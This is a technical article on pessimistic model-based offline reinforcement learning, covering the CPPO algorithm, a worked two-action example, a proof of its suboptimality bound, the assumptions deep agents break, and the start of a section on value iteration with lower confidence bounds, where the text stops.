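# Guarantees for pessimistic model-based offline reinforcement learning, and how deep agents break their assumptions

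## Offline learning with a learned model, and why it needs pessimism

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program observes a situation, acts, receives a numerical reward and moves on to a new situation. The aim is to find a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible over time. In the usual online form, the program gathers its own experience by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, it must learn the rule only from a fixed set of past records, such as those from a hospital or a robot. Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that this is appealing when patients or students are part of the environment, because accurate simulators are hard to build and an online learner's early bad decisions would affect real people.

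Much of the theory rests on pessimism, which means ranking candidate policies by a lower bound on their performance instead of a best guess. Researchers have proved that, under stated assumptions, pessimistic methods can find a policy nearly as good as any that the data covers well. Systems built from deep neural networks also use pessimism, but they may not satisfy the theorems' assumptions, so anyone citing a theorem for such a system has to check each assumption.

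### States, policies, values and data

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state and action, a starting state (or a distribution over starting states), a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and the dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. Its value is the expected sum of the rewards it collects, with a reward $t$ steps away shrunk by $\gamma^t$:

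$$V^\pi=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, no value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma=0.9$.

A policy's occupancy is the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair:

$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. The value of $\pi$ is then its average reward under $d^\pi$, divided by $1-\gamma$. This second form is the one that matters offline, because it shows how a policy's value depends on where the policy spends its time, which the records may not cover.

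The offline dataset is a fixed collection of transitions, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) treats the state-action pairs as draws from one fixed distribution. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) makes the weaker assumption that the rewards and next states came from the MDP, and allows the data collector to have chosen actions in any way, even adaptively.

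The learner produces a policy $\hat\pi$ from the dataset. Its suboptimality gap is $V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}$, where $\pi^*$ is the comparator policy and both values are evaluated in the true MDP. The comparator need not be optimal. The data are often insufficient to learn a policy that matches the optimal one, and a decent policy that the data cover well is then a more useful comparator.

### Two routes to a policy

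Model-based methods estimate the dynamics, and the rewards if they are unknown, and then plan as though the estimated model were correct. With few states, the learner estimates the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$ as the fraction of times in the data that taking $a$ in $s$ led to $s'$. With many states, it fits a model from a chosen class, such as neural networks of a given shape, by maximum likelihood. It can then plan using rollouts, which are sequences of steps simulated in the learned model.

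The value-based route skips the dynamics and estimates the function $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected discounted reward from taking $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. This function satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\,Q^\pi(s',\pi(s'))\big],$$

so a learner can begin with an arbitrary guess, compute the right-hand side from the recorded transitions, fit a new function to the result and repeat. The target of each fit contains the learner's own previous estimate, a practice known as bootstrapping.

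Value-based and model-based methods rest on different assumptions. Uehara and Sun list three requirements for the classic value-based algorithm, fitted Q-iteration. The data must cover every policy, the function class must contain the optimal $Q$, and the class must be Bellman complete, meaning that one step of reward plus discounted next value, applied to any function in the class, gives another function in the class. Completeness is an odd condition because enlarging the class can break it. Without it, repeated fitting can diverge even with unlimited data, exact optimisation and a one-parameter class that contains the right answer, as in a result of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that Jiang and Xie recall. Model-based methods don't need completeness, but they do need realizability of the dynamics, meaning that the true dynamics belong to the model class. Uehara and Sun concede that people usually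 consider this a stronger assumption than realizability of a value function.

### The deep agent

A modern deep agent takes both routes at once. The example used here is a composite of parts in current use. Its encoder, a stack of network layers, turns the raw state into a vector called the representation. Several small output networks, called heads, take this vector as input. The dynamics head predicts the next state, the reward head predicts the reward, and the value head predicts the $Q$ of the current policy. A separate network, the actor, is the policy.

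The agent estimates uncertainty with an ensemble, several networks trained on the same task, in the hope that they disagree where data are scarce. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) measure the uncertainty $U(s,a)$ as the standard deviation of the members' mean predictions. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model* (2026) reduces the compute by putting five prediction heads, each trained on its own random resample of the data, on one recurrent model. It uses the variance across their means to decide where to cut a rollout short. In *IPD* (2026), each ensemble member predicts a whole distribution of next states. This separates ignorance of the dynamics, which shrinks with more data, from randomness in the environment, which does not. Only the ignorance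 should show up as disagreement between members.

Training the policy goes roughly as follows. The agent draws a recorded state, lets the actor choose actions and simulates $H$ steps in the learned model. From each predicted reward $\hat r_j$ it subtracts a penalty proportional to the uncertainty. Then it trains the value head at the first state and action towards

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\big(\hat r_j-\lambda\,U(\hat s_j,\hat a_j)\big)+\gamma^H\,\hat Q\big(\hat s_H,\pi(\hat s_H)\big),$$

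where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty and $\hat Q$ is the value head itself. Finally it adjusts the actor towards actions that the value head rates highly, and starts again. Ni and colleagues describe the usual practice as a combination of such penalties with short rollouts, because errors in the model compound from step to step. Short rollouts, though, lean heavily on bootstrapping. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $H=5$ the value head's own output enters the target with weight $0.9^5\approx0.59$. A theorem about planning in a learned model says nothing, on its own, about that term.

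### A decision with two actions

A small example shows what goes wrong without pessimism. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The start state has reward 0 and two actions. Action $a$ leads to a state with reward 0.6. Action $b$ leads with probability 0.4 to a state with reward 1, and otherwise to a state with reward 0. The agent never leaves whichever of these three states it reaches, and receives that state's reward at every step. The learner is given all of this except where the two actions lead, which it has to estimate.

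Rewards begin one step after the choice, so a state that gives reward $c$ at every step forever contributes $c(0.9+0.9^2+\dots)=9c$. Action $a$ is worth $9\times0.6=5.4$ and action $b$ is worth $9\times0.4=3.6$. Under the policy that picks $a$, the discounted occupancy is 0.1 at the start and 0.9 in the state with reward 0.6, which again gives $0.9\times0.6/0.1=5.4$.

The data hold 1,000 tries of $a$ and 5 of $b$. By luck, 4 of the 5 reached the state that pays 1.

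| Action | Tries in the data | Estimated chance of the good outcome | Estimated value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1,000 | outcome certain | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| $b$ | 5 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 7.2 | 3.6 |

A planner that acts on its best estimates chooses $b$, estimated at 7.2, over $a$, estimated at 5.4. The true value of $b$ is only 3.6, so the planner's suboptimality gap relative to the comparator that picks $a$ is 1.8, a third of the comparator's value. A value-based method does no better here, because regressing on the five recorded outcomes of $b$ also gives $0.9\times(4/5)\times10=7.2$.

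How unlucky does the learner have to be? The estimate for $b$ beats 5.4 when at least 4 of 5 tries succeed, and with a true chance of 0.4 the probability of that is

$$5(0.4)^4(0.6)+(0.4)^5=0.0768+0.0102\approx0.087,$$

or 8.7%. (Three successes produce an exact tie, which this calculation awards to $a$.) Nor is the dataset a poor one by the usual standards: 99.5% of the recorded choices are of the better action.

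### Why maximising picks out errors

Over many repetitions of the data collection, the estimate of $b$ averages 3.6, the true value, so it is unbiased. But the planner acts on it only when it is the largest estimate, and in those repetitions it averages about 7.4. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation. The errors would average out if the policy were chosen independently of the data, but the policy and the errors come from the same data, so the choice favours actions whose errors happen to be positive. Across all repetitions, the planner predicts an average of 5.58 from its chosen action but receives 5.24.

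This problem gets worse with more alternatives. If there were ten actions like $b$, each tried five times, the chance that at least one looks better than $a$ would rise from 8.7% to about 60%. An actor network trained to maximize the value head's output searches over far more than ten candidates, often over a continuous range of actions.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, analyse a similar example, in which the best action always gives a reward of 1/2 and the others give 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. If one of the others appears once in the data and happens to give 1, it looks like the best action. They also prove that a larger dataset need not help, since it can still contain few records of some actions. For every sample size from 500 upwards, there is a one-state problem with rewards between 0 and 1 in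 which over 90% of the records concern the best action, but choosing the action with the highest estimated reward gives an expected reward nearly 0.3 below the best action's. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, conclude more generally that a naive method may need data that are informative about every policy, including bad ones, to guarantee a near-optimal choice.

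### What pessimism changes

A pessimistic learner estimates the lowest value each policy could have, given the data, and picks the policy for which this value is highest. One way to do this is to keep a version space, the set of all models that fit the data well enough, and score each policy by its lowest value under any of them. Another is to subtract a penalty from the estimates that is larger where there is less data. In the example, five tries cannot rule out success rates well below 0.6, so $b$ now ranks below $a$. The learner's estimate of $b$ may still be wrong, but the error no longer leads it to choose $b$. Its loss depends on how far it underestimates the comparator, which is not far here because the comparator was tried 1,000 times.

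Pessimism can also lead to a worse choice. If the true chance of success had been 0.8, the pessimistic planner would still have chosen $a$ given the same data, and it would have given up $7.2-5.4=1.8$, exactly what the best-estimate planner loses in the original problem. Pessimism competes with policies that the data support, but it does not find the best policy in general.

Ni and colleagues object to accepting this drawback by default. They prefer a Bayesian agent, which averages over the plausible models and keeps learning once it is deployed. In their example, an agent has 100 rounds to choose between one action with a known average reward of 0.5 and another that never appears in the data. A heavily penalised agent always takes the known action, while the Bayesian agent tries the unknown one and keeps it if it turns out better. This seems right when a failed experiment wastes only one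 round out of a hundred. In the earlier two-action problem, however, the experiment is irreversible. If every success rate is equally likely beforehand, 4 successes in 5 tries give an average rate of 5/7, hence a value of 6.4 for $b$, and the Bayesian agent makes the same mistake as the best-estimate planner. Its choice is correct on average over the worlds its prior describes, whereas the pessimistic guarantees concern the one world the data came from and therefore need assumptions about that world.

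### The assumptions to check

Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, warns that people who apply bounds for linear models to arbitrary deep-network features violate realizability and may gain a confidence they have not earned. For the deep agent described above, the conditions to check are these:

- The data cover the comparator, so that every state-action pair on which it spends much of its time also has a fair share of the records.
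- The model class contains the true dynamics.
- The penalty is valid: with high probability, and at all state-action pairs at once, it is at least as large as the error of the dynamics and reward heads that it guards against.
- The shared encoder preserves every difference between states that matters for predicting rewards, next states and values.
- The value head can represent the targets that bootstrapping sets for it, or else the rollouts run long enough for discounting to make its errors small.
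- The optimiser comes close to the policy that the pessimistic objective ranks highest, and the designers chose settings such as $\lambda$ and $H$ without testing candidates in the real environment.

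## What the general guarantee promises and how it is proved

A theorem by Uehara and Sun holds for every MDP with rewards between 0 and 1, provided the model class contains the true dynamics and the data cover the comparator. The proof is short, so one can check whether the theorem applies to a given agent by looking for the first line of the proof that fails for that agent.

### The algorithm

Uehara and Sun call their algorithm Constrained Pessimistic Policy Optimization, or CPPO. A model $P$ gives the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of each next state. The learner knows the reward function and has a class $\mathcal M$ of models, assumed finite for now, and a class $\Pi$ of policies. The true dynamics are $P^\star$, and $V_P^\pi$ is the value that policy $\pi$ would have if $P$ were true, so the policy's real value is $V_{P^\star}^\pi$. The algorithm takes $n$ recorded transitions $(s_i,a_i,s_i')$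 and has three steps.

1. Fit a model by maximum likelihood. The fit $\hat P$ is the member of $\mathcal M$ with the highest average log-likelihood, $\frac1n\sum_i \ln P(s_i'|s_i,a_i)$.
2. Keep every model that is close to the fit on the data. These models form the version space:
$$\mathcal M_D=\Big\{P\in\mathcal M:\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{TV}\big(\hat P(\cdot|s_i,a_i),P(\cdot|s_i,a_i)\big)^2\le\xi\Big\}.$$
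3. Choose the policy whose worst value over the version space is highest:
$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal M_D}V_P^\pi.$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It ranges from 0 to 1. The average in step 2 covers only the recorded state-action pairs, so a model can stay in the version space while being badly wrong about pairs that are missing from the data. If a policy reaches such pairs, the minimum in step 3 will come from a model in which the policy does badly there.

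A second version of the algorithm changes only the constraint, keeping every model whose average log-likelihood is within a tolerance $\bar\zeta$ of the best in the class. This is generally easier to compute, because it needs only the probability each model assigns to the observed next states. In both versions the tolerance is a constant times $\ln(c'|\mathcal M|/\delta)/n$, where $|\mathcal M|$ is the number of models, $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure and $c'$ is another constant.

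In the two-action problem, suppose the class contains eleven models, all of which correctly send action $a$ to the state with reward 0.6. They differ in the success rate of $b$, which is 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. With $\delta=0.05$, CPPO keeps a model if its total log-likelihood is within $\ln(2\times11/0.05)\approx6.09$ of the best, a tolerance that the proof below justifies. If $b$ succeeds in 4 of 5 tries, the best-fitting rate is 0.8, with a log-likelihood of $4\ln0.8+\ln0.2\approx-2.50$, so the cut-off is $-8.59$. CPPO keeps the model with rate 0.2, whose log-likelihood is $-6.66$, and excludes the one with rate 0.1, whose log-likelihood is $-9.32$. It also excludes rates 0 and 1, because neither can produce both successes and a failure. The lowest remaining value of $b$ is $9\times0.2=1.8$, compared with 5.4 for $a$, so CPPO picks $a$.

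With the same tolerance, the total variation version keeps all eleven models, including the one in which $b$ never succeeds. Its constraint measures only the distance from the fit, and the five tries of $b$ carry little weight among 1,005 records. This version therefore rates $b$ at 0 and also picks $a$.

### The theorem

Suppose that $P^\star$ is in $\mathcal M$, that the recorded state-action pairs are independent draws from a distribution $\rho$, and that each next state came from $P^\star$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the dataset, every comparator $\pi^*$ in $\Pi$ satisfies

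$$V_{P^\star}^{\pi^*}-V_{P^\star}^{\hat\pi}\ \le\ \frac{c}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi^*}\ln(c'|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The left side is the suboptimality gap. The constants $c$ and $c'$ are the same for every problem, though Uehara and Sun leave them unspecified. The size of the class enters only through its logarithm, so squaring the number of models merely doubles that term (leaving $\delta$ aside). The remaining symbol, $C_{\pi^*}$, is the coverage coefficient:

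$$C_{\pi^*}=\sup_{P\in\mathcal M}\frac{\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi^*}}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P(\cdot|s,a),P^\star(\cdot|s,a))^2\big]}{\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P(\cdot|s,a),P^\star(\cdot|s,a))^2\big]}.$$

For each wrong model, the ratio divides the model's error where the comparator goes by its error where the data lie. If some model in the class is right wherever there are data but wrong where the comparator goes, $C_{\pi^*}$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The coefficient is never larger than the maximum ratio of the comparator's occupancy to the data's density, and it can be much smaller because it depends only on errors that models in the class can make.

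In the example, the comparator that picks $a$ has a coefficient of 0, because the eleven models agree everywhere it visits. For the comparator that picks $b$, the models disagree only at the choice of $b$. That choice makes up 0.1 of this comparator's occupancy but, if $\rho$ has the same proportions as the records, only 5/1,005 of the data, so the coefficient is $0.1\times1{,}005/5=20.1$.

The bound holds for all comparators at once, and the algorithm never uses $\pi^*$ or $C_{\pi^*}$. On the same favourable draw of the data, the bound limits how far the learned policy can fall short of both an excellent policy with moderate coverage and a decent policy with excellent coverage, so the stronger of the two guarantees applies. If a single policy collected the data and $\rho$ is its occupancy, that policy has a coefficient of at most 1. With enough data, the learned policy therefore can't be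 much worse than the policy that collected it.

The comparators may even be history-dependent, choosing actions based on everything that has happened so far. This matters when the data cover a good history-dependent policy but not the optimal policy. Uehara and Sun remark that the algorithm can still restrict its own search to Markov policies, which use only the current state. This is correct because every history-dependent policy has a Markov counterpart with the same occupancy in the true MDP, and hence the same value and coverage coefficient, and the theorem already applies to that Markov policy. Uehara and Sun instead argue that in any single model, some Markov policy does as well as the best history-dependent one. That argument is not enough, because CPPO compares worst cases over many models, and a history-dependent policy can use early transitions to work out which model it is in.

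### The proof

For a finite class and the likelihood version of the constraint, we can give the whole argument with explicit constants. Let $L=\ln(2|\mathcal M|/\delta)$ and let the tolerance be $\bar\zeta=L/n$.

**The truth stays in the version space.** Take any model $P$ and multiply together the ratios $P(s_i'|s_i,a_i)/P^\star(s_i'|s_i,a_i)$ over the dataset. Each ratio has an expected value of at most 1 when the next state comes from $P^\star$, because

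$$\sum_{s'}P^\star(s'|s,a)\,\frac{P(s'|s,a)}{P^\star(s'|s,a)}\le1,$$

where the sum runs over the next states that are possible under $P^\star$. The product therefore also has an expected value of at most 1. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean at most 1 exceeds $K$ with probability at most $1/K$. With $K=2|\mathcal M|/\delta$, the chance that this model's product exceeds $K$ is at most $\delta/(2|\mathcal M|)$. Adding up these chances over all the models gives at most $\delta/2$. Otherwise, no model beats the truth's total log-likelihood by more than $L$, and the truth passes the test, provided it was in the class to begin with.

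**Every surviving model is close to the truth on the data distribution.** The same argument works with the square roots of the ratios. For one transition drawn from $\rho$ and $P^\star$, the expected square root is $1-h(P)$, where

$$h(P)=\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\rho}\Big[\tfrac12\sum_{s'}\big(\sqrt{P(s'|s,a)}-\sqrt{P^\star(s'|s,a)}\big)^2\Big].$$

This is the average squared Hellinger distance between the model and the truth. For $n$ independent transitions, the expected product of the square roots is $(1-h(P))^n\le e^{-n\,h(P)}$. Markov's inequality then shows that, except with probability $\delta/2$, all models satisfy

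$$\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^n\ln\frac{P(s_i'|s_i,a_i)}{P^\star(s_i'|s_i,a_i)}\ \le\ L-n\,h(P).$$

A surviving model's total log-likelihood is at most $L$ below the best, and so at most $L$ below the truth's. The left side is then at least $-L/2$, which gives $h(P)\le 3L/(2n)$. Squared total variation is at most twice the squared Hellinger distance, so every survivor satisfies

$$\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P(\cdot|s,a),P^\star(\cdot|s,a))^2\big]\le\frac{3L}{n}.$$

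For the total variation version, Uehara and Sun start from a standard error bound for maximum likelihood. They then use Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far a sample average strays from its expected value. The result is the same except for the constants.

**The worst-case value is a lower bound for every policy.** Let $\hat V^\pi=\min_{P\in\mathcal M_D}V_P^\pi$. Since $P^\star$ is in $\mathcal M_D$, $\hat V^\pi\le V_{P^\star}^\pi$. This holds for all policies simultaneously, including the one the algorithm chooses.

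**Only the comparator's evaluation error remains.** Split the gap into three differences:

$$V_{P^\star}^{\pi^*}-V_{P^\star}^{\hat\pi}=\big(V_{P^\star}^{\pi^*}-\hat V^{\pi^*}\big)+\big(\hat V^{\pi^*}-\hat V^{\hat\pi}\big)+\big(\hat V^{\hat\pi}-V_{P^\star}^{\hat\pi}\big).$$

The middle difference is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ maximises $\hat V$, and the last is at most zero because $\hat V$ is a lower bound. So the gap is at most $V_{P^\star}^{\pi^*}-\hat V^{\pi^*}$, the amount by which the learner underestimates the comparator's value. This bound holds however much the learner underestimates the values of other policies. In the example, the evaluation error is 0 for the comparator $a$ and $3.6-1.8=1.8$ for the comparator $b$.

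**A small error in the model means a small error in value.** This is the simulation lemma, which Uehara and Sun take from earlier work. To derive it, imagine a world that follows the true dynamics for the first $t$ transitions and the model $P$ from then on, and let $W_t$ be the value of $\pi$ in it. Then $W_0=V_P^\pi$, and $W_t$ approaches $V_{P^\star}^\pi$ as $t$ grows. The worlds behind $W_t$ and $W_{t+1}$ differ in a single transition, the one that leaves $s_t$. Everything before it follows the truth in both, and everything after it follows the model in both. Hence

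$$W_{t+1}-W_t=\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb E\Big[\mathbb E_{s'\sim P^\star(\cdot|s_t,a_t)}V_P^\pi(s')-\mathbb E_{s'\sim P(\cdot|s_t,a_t)}V_P^\pi(s')\Big],$$

where $V_P^\pi(s')$ is the value of continuing from $s'$ in the model, and the outer expectation is over the states and actions that $\pi$ reaches under the true dynamics. Adding up these differences over all $t$ turns the discounted sum into an average under the occupancy:

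$$V_{P^\star}^\pi-V_P^\pi=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\Big[\mathbb E_{s'\sim P^\star}V_P^\pi(s')-\mathbb E_{s'\sim P}V_P^\pi(s')\Big].$$

Values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the averages of such a quantity under two distributions differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times their total variation distance. Therefore

$$\big|V_{P^\star}^\pi-V_P^\pi\big|\le\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P(\cdot|s,a),P^\star(\cdot|s,a))\big].$$

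One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ arises because the model's errors recur as the policy runs, and the other because a single wrong transition can affect all later rewards. For a history-dependent policy, the value of continuing also depends on the past, but its range is the same, so the bound is unchanged. In the example, take the policy $b$ and the model with success rate 0.2. The models differ at a pair with occupancy 0.1, where the distance between them is $0.4-0.2=0.2$, so the bound is $90\times0.1\times0.2=1.8$. This equals the true error, so the lemma's bound cannot be tightened in general.

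**Coverage moves the error onto the data.** Apply the lemma to the comparator and to the model $P$ in the version space that gives it its lowest value. An average is at most the square root of the average square, so

$$\mathbb E_{d^{\pi^*}}[\mathrm{TV}]\le\sqrt{\mathbb E_{d^{\pi^*}}[\mathrm{TV}^2]}\le\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}\,\mathbb E_\rho[\mathrm{TV}^2]}\le\sqrt{\frac{3\,C_{\pi^*}L}{n}}.$$

Multiplying by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ gives the theorem, with $c=\sqrt3$ and $c'=2$:

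$$V_{P^\star}^{\pi^*}-V_{P^\star}^{\hat\pi}\le\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{3\,C_{\pi^*}\ln(2|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The result can be very loose. In the example, it bounds the gap to the comparator $b$ by 54, even though no value in that problem exceeds 10.

### Where each assumption enters

| Line of the proof | What it assumes | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The truth stays in the version space | Realizability: $P^\star\in\mathcal M$ | The minimum runs over wrong models only and can lie above the true value |
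| Survivors are close to the truth under $\rho$ | Independent transitions from one distribution, and many more of them than the log-size of the class | Models that fit the records may still be wrong under $\rho$ |
| The worst-case value is a lower bound | An exact minimum over models, each evaluated over the full horizon | The number that the policy maximises may exceed its true value |
| Only the comparator's error remains | An exact maximum over policies | Any shortfall in the maximum adds to the gap |
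| Model error bounds value error | Known rewards between 0 and 1, and full-horizon values | Errors in the reward or in a learned value enter as extra terms |
| Coverage moves the error onto the data | A finite $C_{\pi^*}$ | The bound is infinite |
| The gap describes performance in use | Deployment in the environment that produced the data | The theorem concerns an environment that the policy no longer faces |

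The independence assumption is a simplification, because records usually come in trajectories. Jiang and Xie point out that a proof must then account for the dependence between transitions from the same trajectory. The second line of the proof needs more care, but the first still holds, even if the data collector chose actions adaptively, because each ratio has a mean of at most 1 whatever the earlier records were.

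Uehara and Sun call the extension to unknown rewards straightforward. If the learner uses an estimated reward $\hat r$ in place of the true $r$, the derivation of the simulation lemma adds the term $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[r-\hat r]$ to the difference in value. The version space must then contain reward functions, including the true one, as well as dynamics, and the data must cover the comparator for errors in the reward as well as in the dynamics.

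Exact optimisation is a much stronger assumption. Step 3 requires finding the worst model for each policy and then the best policy against those worst models. Uehara and Sun concede that this is not computationally efficient. They point to planning methods for robust MDPs, which solve such max-min problems when there are few states. For larger problems, they suggest approximate versions of those methods and leave the theoretical justification to future work.

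The theorem requires full-horizon evaluation, which is easy to overlook because it is part of the definition of $V_P^\pi$. The deep agent's training target is a short rollout plus the value head's output. This is generally not the policy's value in any model in the version space, so it is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the policy's true value, even when the version space contains the true model.

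CPPO has no reward penalty, ensemble, shared encoder or value head, so its theorem doesn't directly cover an agent built from them. However, the proof's split into three differences works for any $\hat V$ that lies below the true value of every policy. That step therefore also applies to an agent that subtracts penalties, if someone proves that its penalised values are lower bounds.

### How much data the bound asks for

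Solving the theorem for $n$, with the unspecified constants set to 1, gives the number of transitions that guarantees a gap of at most $g$:

$$n=\frac{C_{\pi^*}\ln(|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^4\,g^2}.$$

The table uses $C_{\pi^*}=10$ and $\delta=0.05$.

| Discount factor | Guaranteed gap | Size of the class | Transitions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 out of 10 | a million models | 1.7 million |
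| 0.99 | 10 out of 100 | a million models | 170 million |
| 0.9 | 1 out of 10 | log-size of a million | $10^{11}$ |

In the first row, $\ln(10^6/0.05)\approx16.8$, so $n=10\times16.8/10^{-4}\approx1.7$ million. The explicit constants from the proof raise this to 4.3 million, so setting them to 1 doesn't change the order of magnitude. The second row has the same relative accuracy, a tenth of the largest possible value, but its horizon is ten times as long and it requires a hundred times as much data. Halving the gap in any row quadruples $n$.

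A class of a million models is tiny by the standards of deep learning. A neural network has continuous weights, so it defines infinitely many models, and $\ln|\mathcal M|$ needs a substitute. Uehara and Sun replace the number of models with the bracketing number, which is the number of pairs of upper and lower functions, a small distance apart, needed to enclose every model in the class. For models that are linear in $d$ unknown weights, the substitute for $\ln|\mathcal M|$ is about $d$ times a logarithm. For a problem with $|\mathcal S|$ states, $|\mathcal A|$ actions and no other structure, it is $|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|$ times a logarithm. Each free parameter therefore adds roughly one to a few units of log-size, and a network with a million weights has, by this crude count, a log-size of at least a million. The third row follows from this estimate. A robot that recorded ten transitions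 a second would need over 300 years to collect $10^{11}$ transitions.

The theorem states how much data is sufficient, but less may be enough. The proof assumes the worst case at several steps, and counting weights probably overstates how flexibly a trained network can fit data. Still, a numerical guarantee for a particular network requires a smaller measure of its complexity and a value for $C_{\pi^*}$. Without them, the theorem shows only how the gap depends on coverage, horizon and sample size.

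### The same idea applied to value functions

Pessimism over a version space also works without a model of the dynamics. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) applies it to a class $\mathcal F$ of candidate $Q$ functions. Each policy $\pi$ has its own version space, which contains the functions in $\mathcal F$ that nearly satisfy the Bellman equation for $\pi$ on the data. The algorithm scores each policy by the lowest value these functions give it at the start state, and picks the policy with the highest score.

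Checking the Bellman equation on data is harder than checking a likelihood. When next states are random, the average squared difference between $f(s,a)$ and the target $r+\gamma f(s',\pi(s'))$ is positive even for the true $Q$. In the two-action problem, the true value of $b$ is 3.6, but the target is 9 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, so the average squared difference is 19.4. Xie and colleagues therefore subtract the smallest average squared difference that any function in $\mathcal F$ achieves on the same targets. This removes the noise if $\mathcal F$ contains the function that best predicts those targets, which Bellman completeness guarantees. Fitting a model avoids the problem because its target is the recorded next state, which doesn't depend on another estimate.

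If the class is realizable and Bellman complete for every policy in $\Pi$, the method has a bound much like CPPO's:

$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\ \lesssim\ \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C'\ln(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The sign $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant, and $C'$ compares Bellman errors under the comparator with those under the data. The number of policies now appears in the logarithm because each policy has its own version space and the data must be representative for all of them. In CPPO, the data need to be representative only for the models, so one version space serves every policy. Uehara and Sun show that any realizable model class can be converted into value-function classes that meet the assumptions of a slightly generalised version of Xie and colleagues' method. But the resulting bound contains $\ln(|\mathcal M||\Pi|)$, so it cannot cover an unrestricted policy class.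 For a deep agent, the bound therefore also depends on the size of the actor network.

The value-based theorem is more tolerant in two other respects. If the data cover only part of the comparator's occupancy, the uncovered part adds a term to the bound that is small when the functions in the version space nearly agree there. If realizability or completeness holds only approximately, the errors add further terms, whereas CPPO's theorem assumes that the class contains the true model exactly. To allow for approximate realizability, however, Xie and colleagues have to widen the version space in proportion to the realizability error, which requires knowing the size of that error in advance.

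## Planning with lower confidence bounds

CPPO finds its lower bound by searching for the worst plausible model for every policy, which is rarely practical. A second family of methods fits a single model and subtracts a penalty at each state-action pair, with larger penalties where there are fewer records. Planning then takes no more computation than it would without pessimism. But these methods need stronger error estimates, because the penalty has to cover the model's error at each pair separately, while CPPO's proof only requires models that are accurate on average over the data.

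### Value iteration with a penalty

When there are few states, the standard algorithm is value iteration with lower confidence bounds (VI-LCB). Rashidinejad and colleagues analysed it in 2021. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the sharpest current account. The algorithm assumes known rewards and has four steps.

1. Count the records. Let $N(s,a)$ be the number of times the pair $(s,a)$ appears, and let $\hat P(s'|s,a)$ be the fraction of those records that led to $s'$. If the pair never appears, make all next states equally likely.
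2. Choose a penalty $\Gamma(s,a)$ that shrinks as $N(s,a)$ grows.
3. Start from $\hat Q=0$ and repeat the penalised backup
$$\hat Q(s,a)\leftarrow\max\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'|s,a)\hat V(s')-\Gamma(s,a),\;0\Big\},\qquad \hat V(s)=\max_a\hat Q(s,a).$$
4. In each state, take the action with the highest $\hat Q$. This is the greedy policy $\hat\pi$.

Cutting the values off at 0 is safe because no true value is negative. A pair with no records gets a penalty of at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest possible value, so its $\hat Q$ is 0. After $k$ rounds starting from zero, $\hat Q$ is within $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$ of its limit. With $\gamma=0.9$, 66 rounds bring it within 0.01.

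The simplest penalty comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If $n$ independent observations lie in an interval of length $B$, their average exceeds the true mean by more than $B\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at most $\delta$. Here the observations are the values of the recorded next states, which lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the penalty is

$$\Gamma(s,a)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N(s,a)}}.$$

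The designer divides the accepted chance of failure among all state-action pairs and both directions of error, so that the bound holds for all of them at once. This increases only the logarithm in the bound.

### The two-action problem

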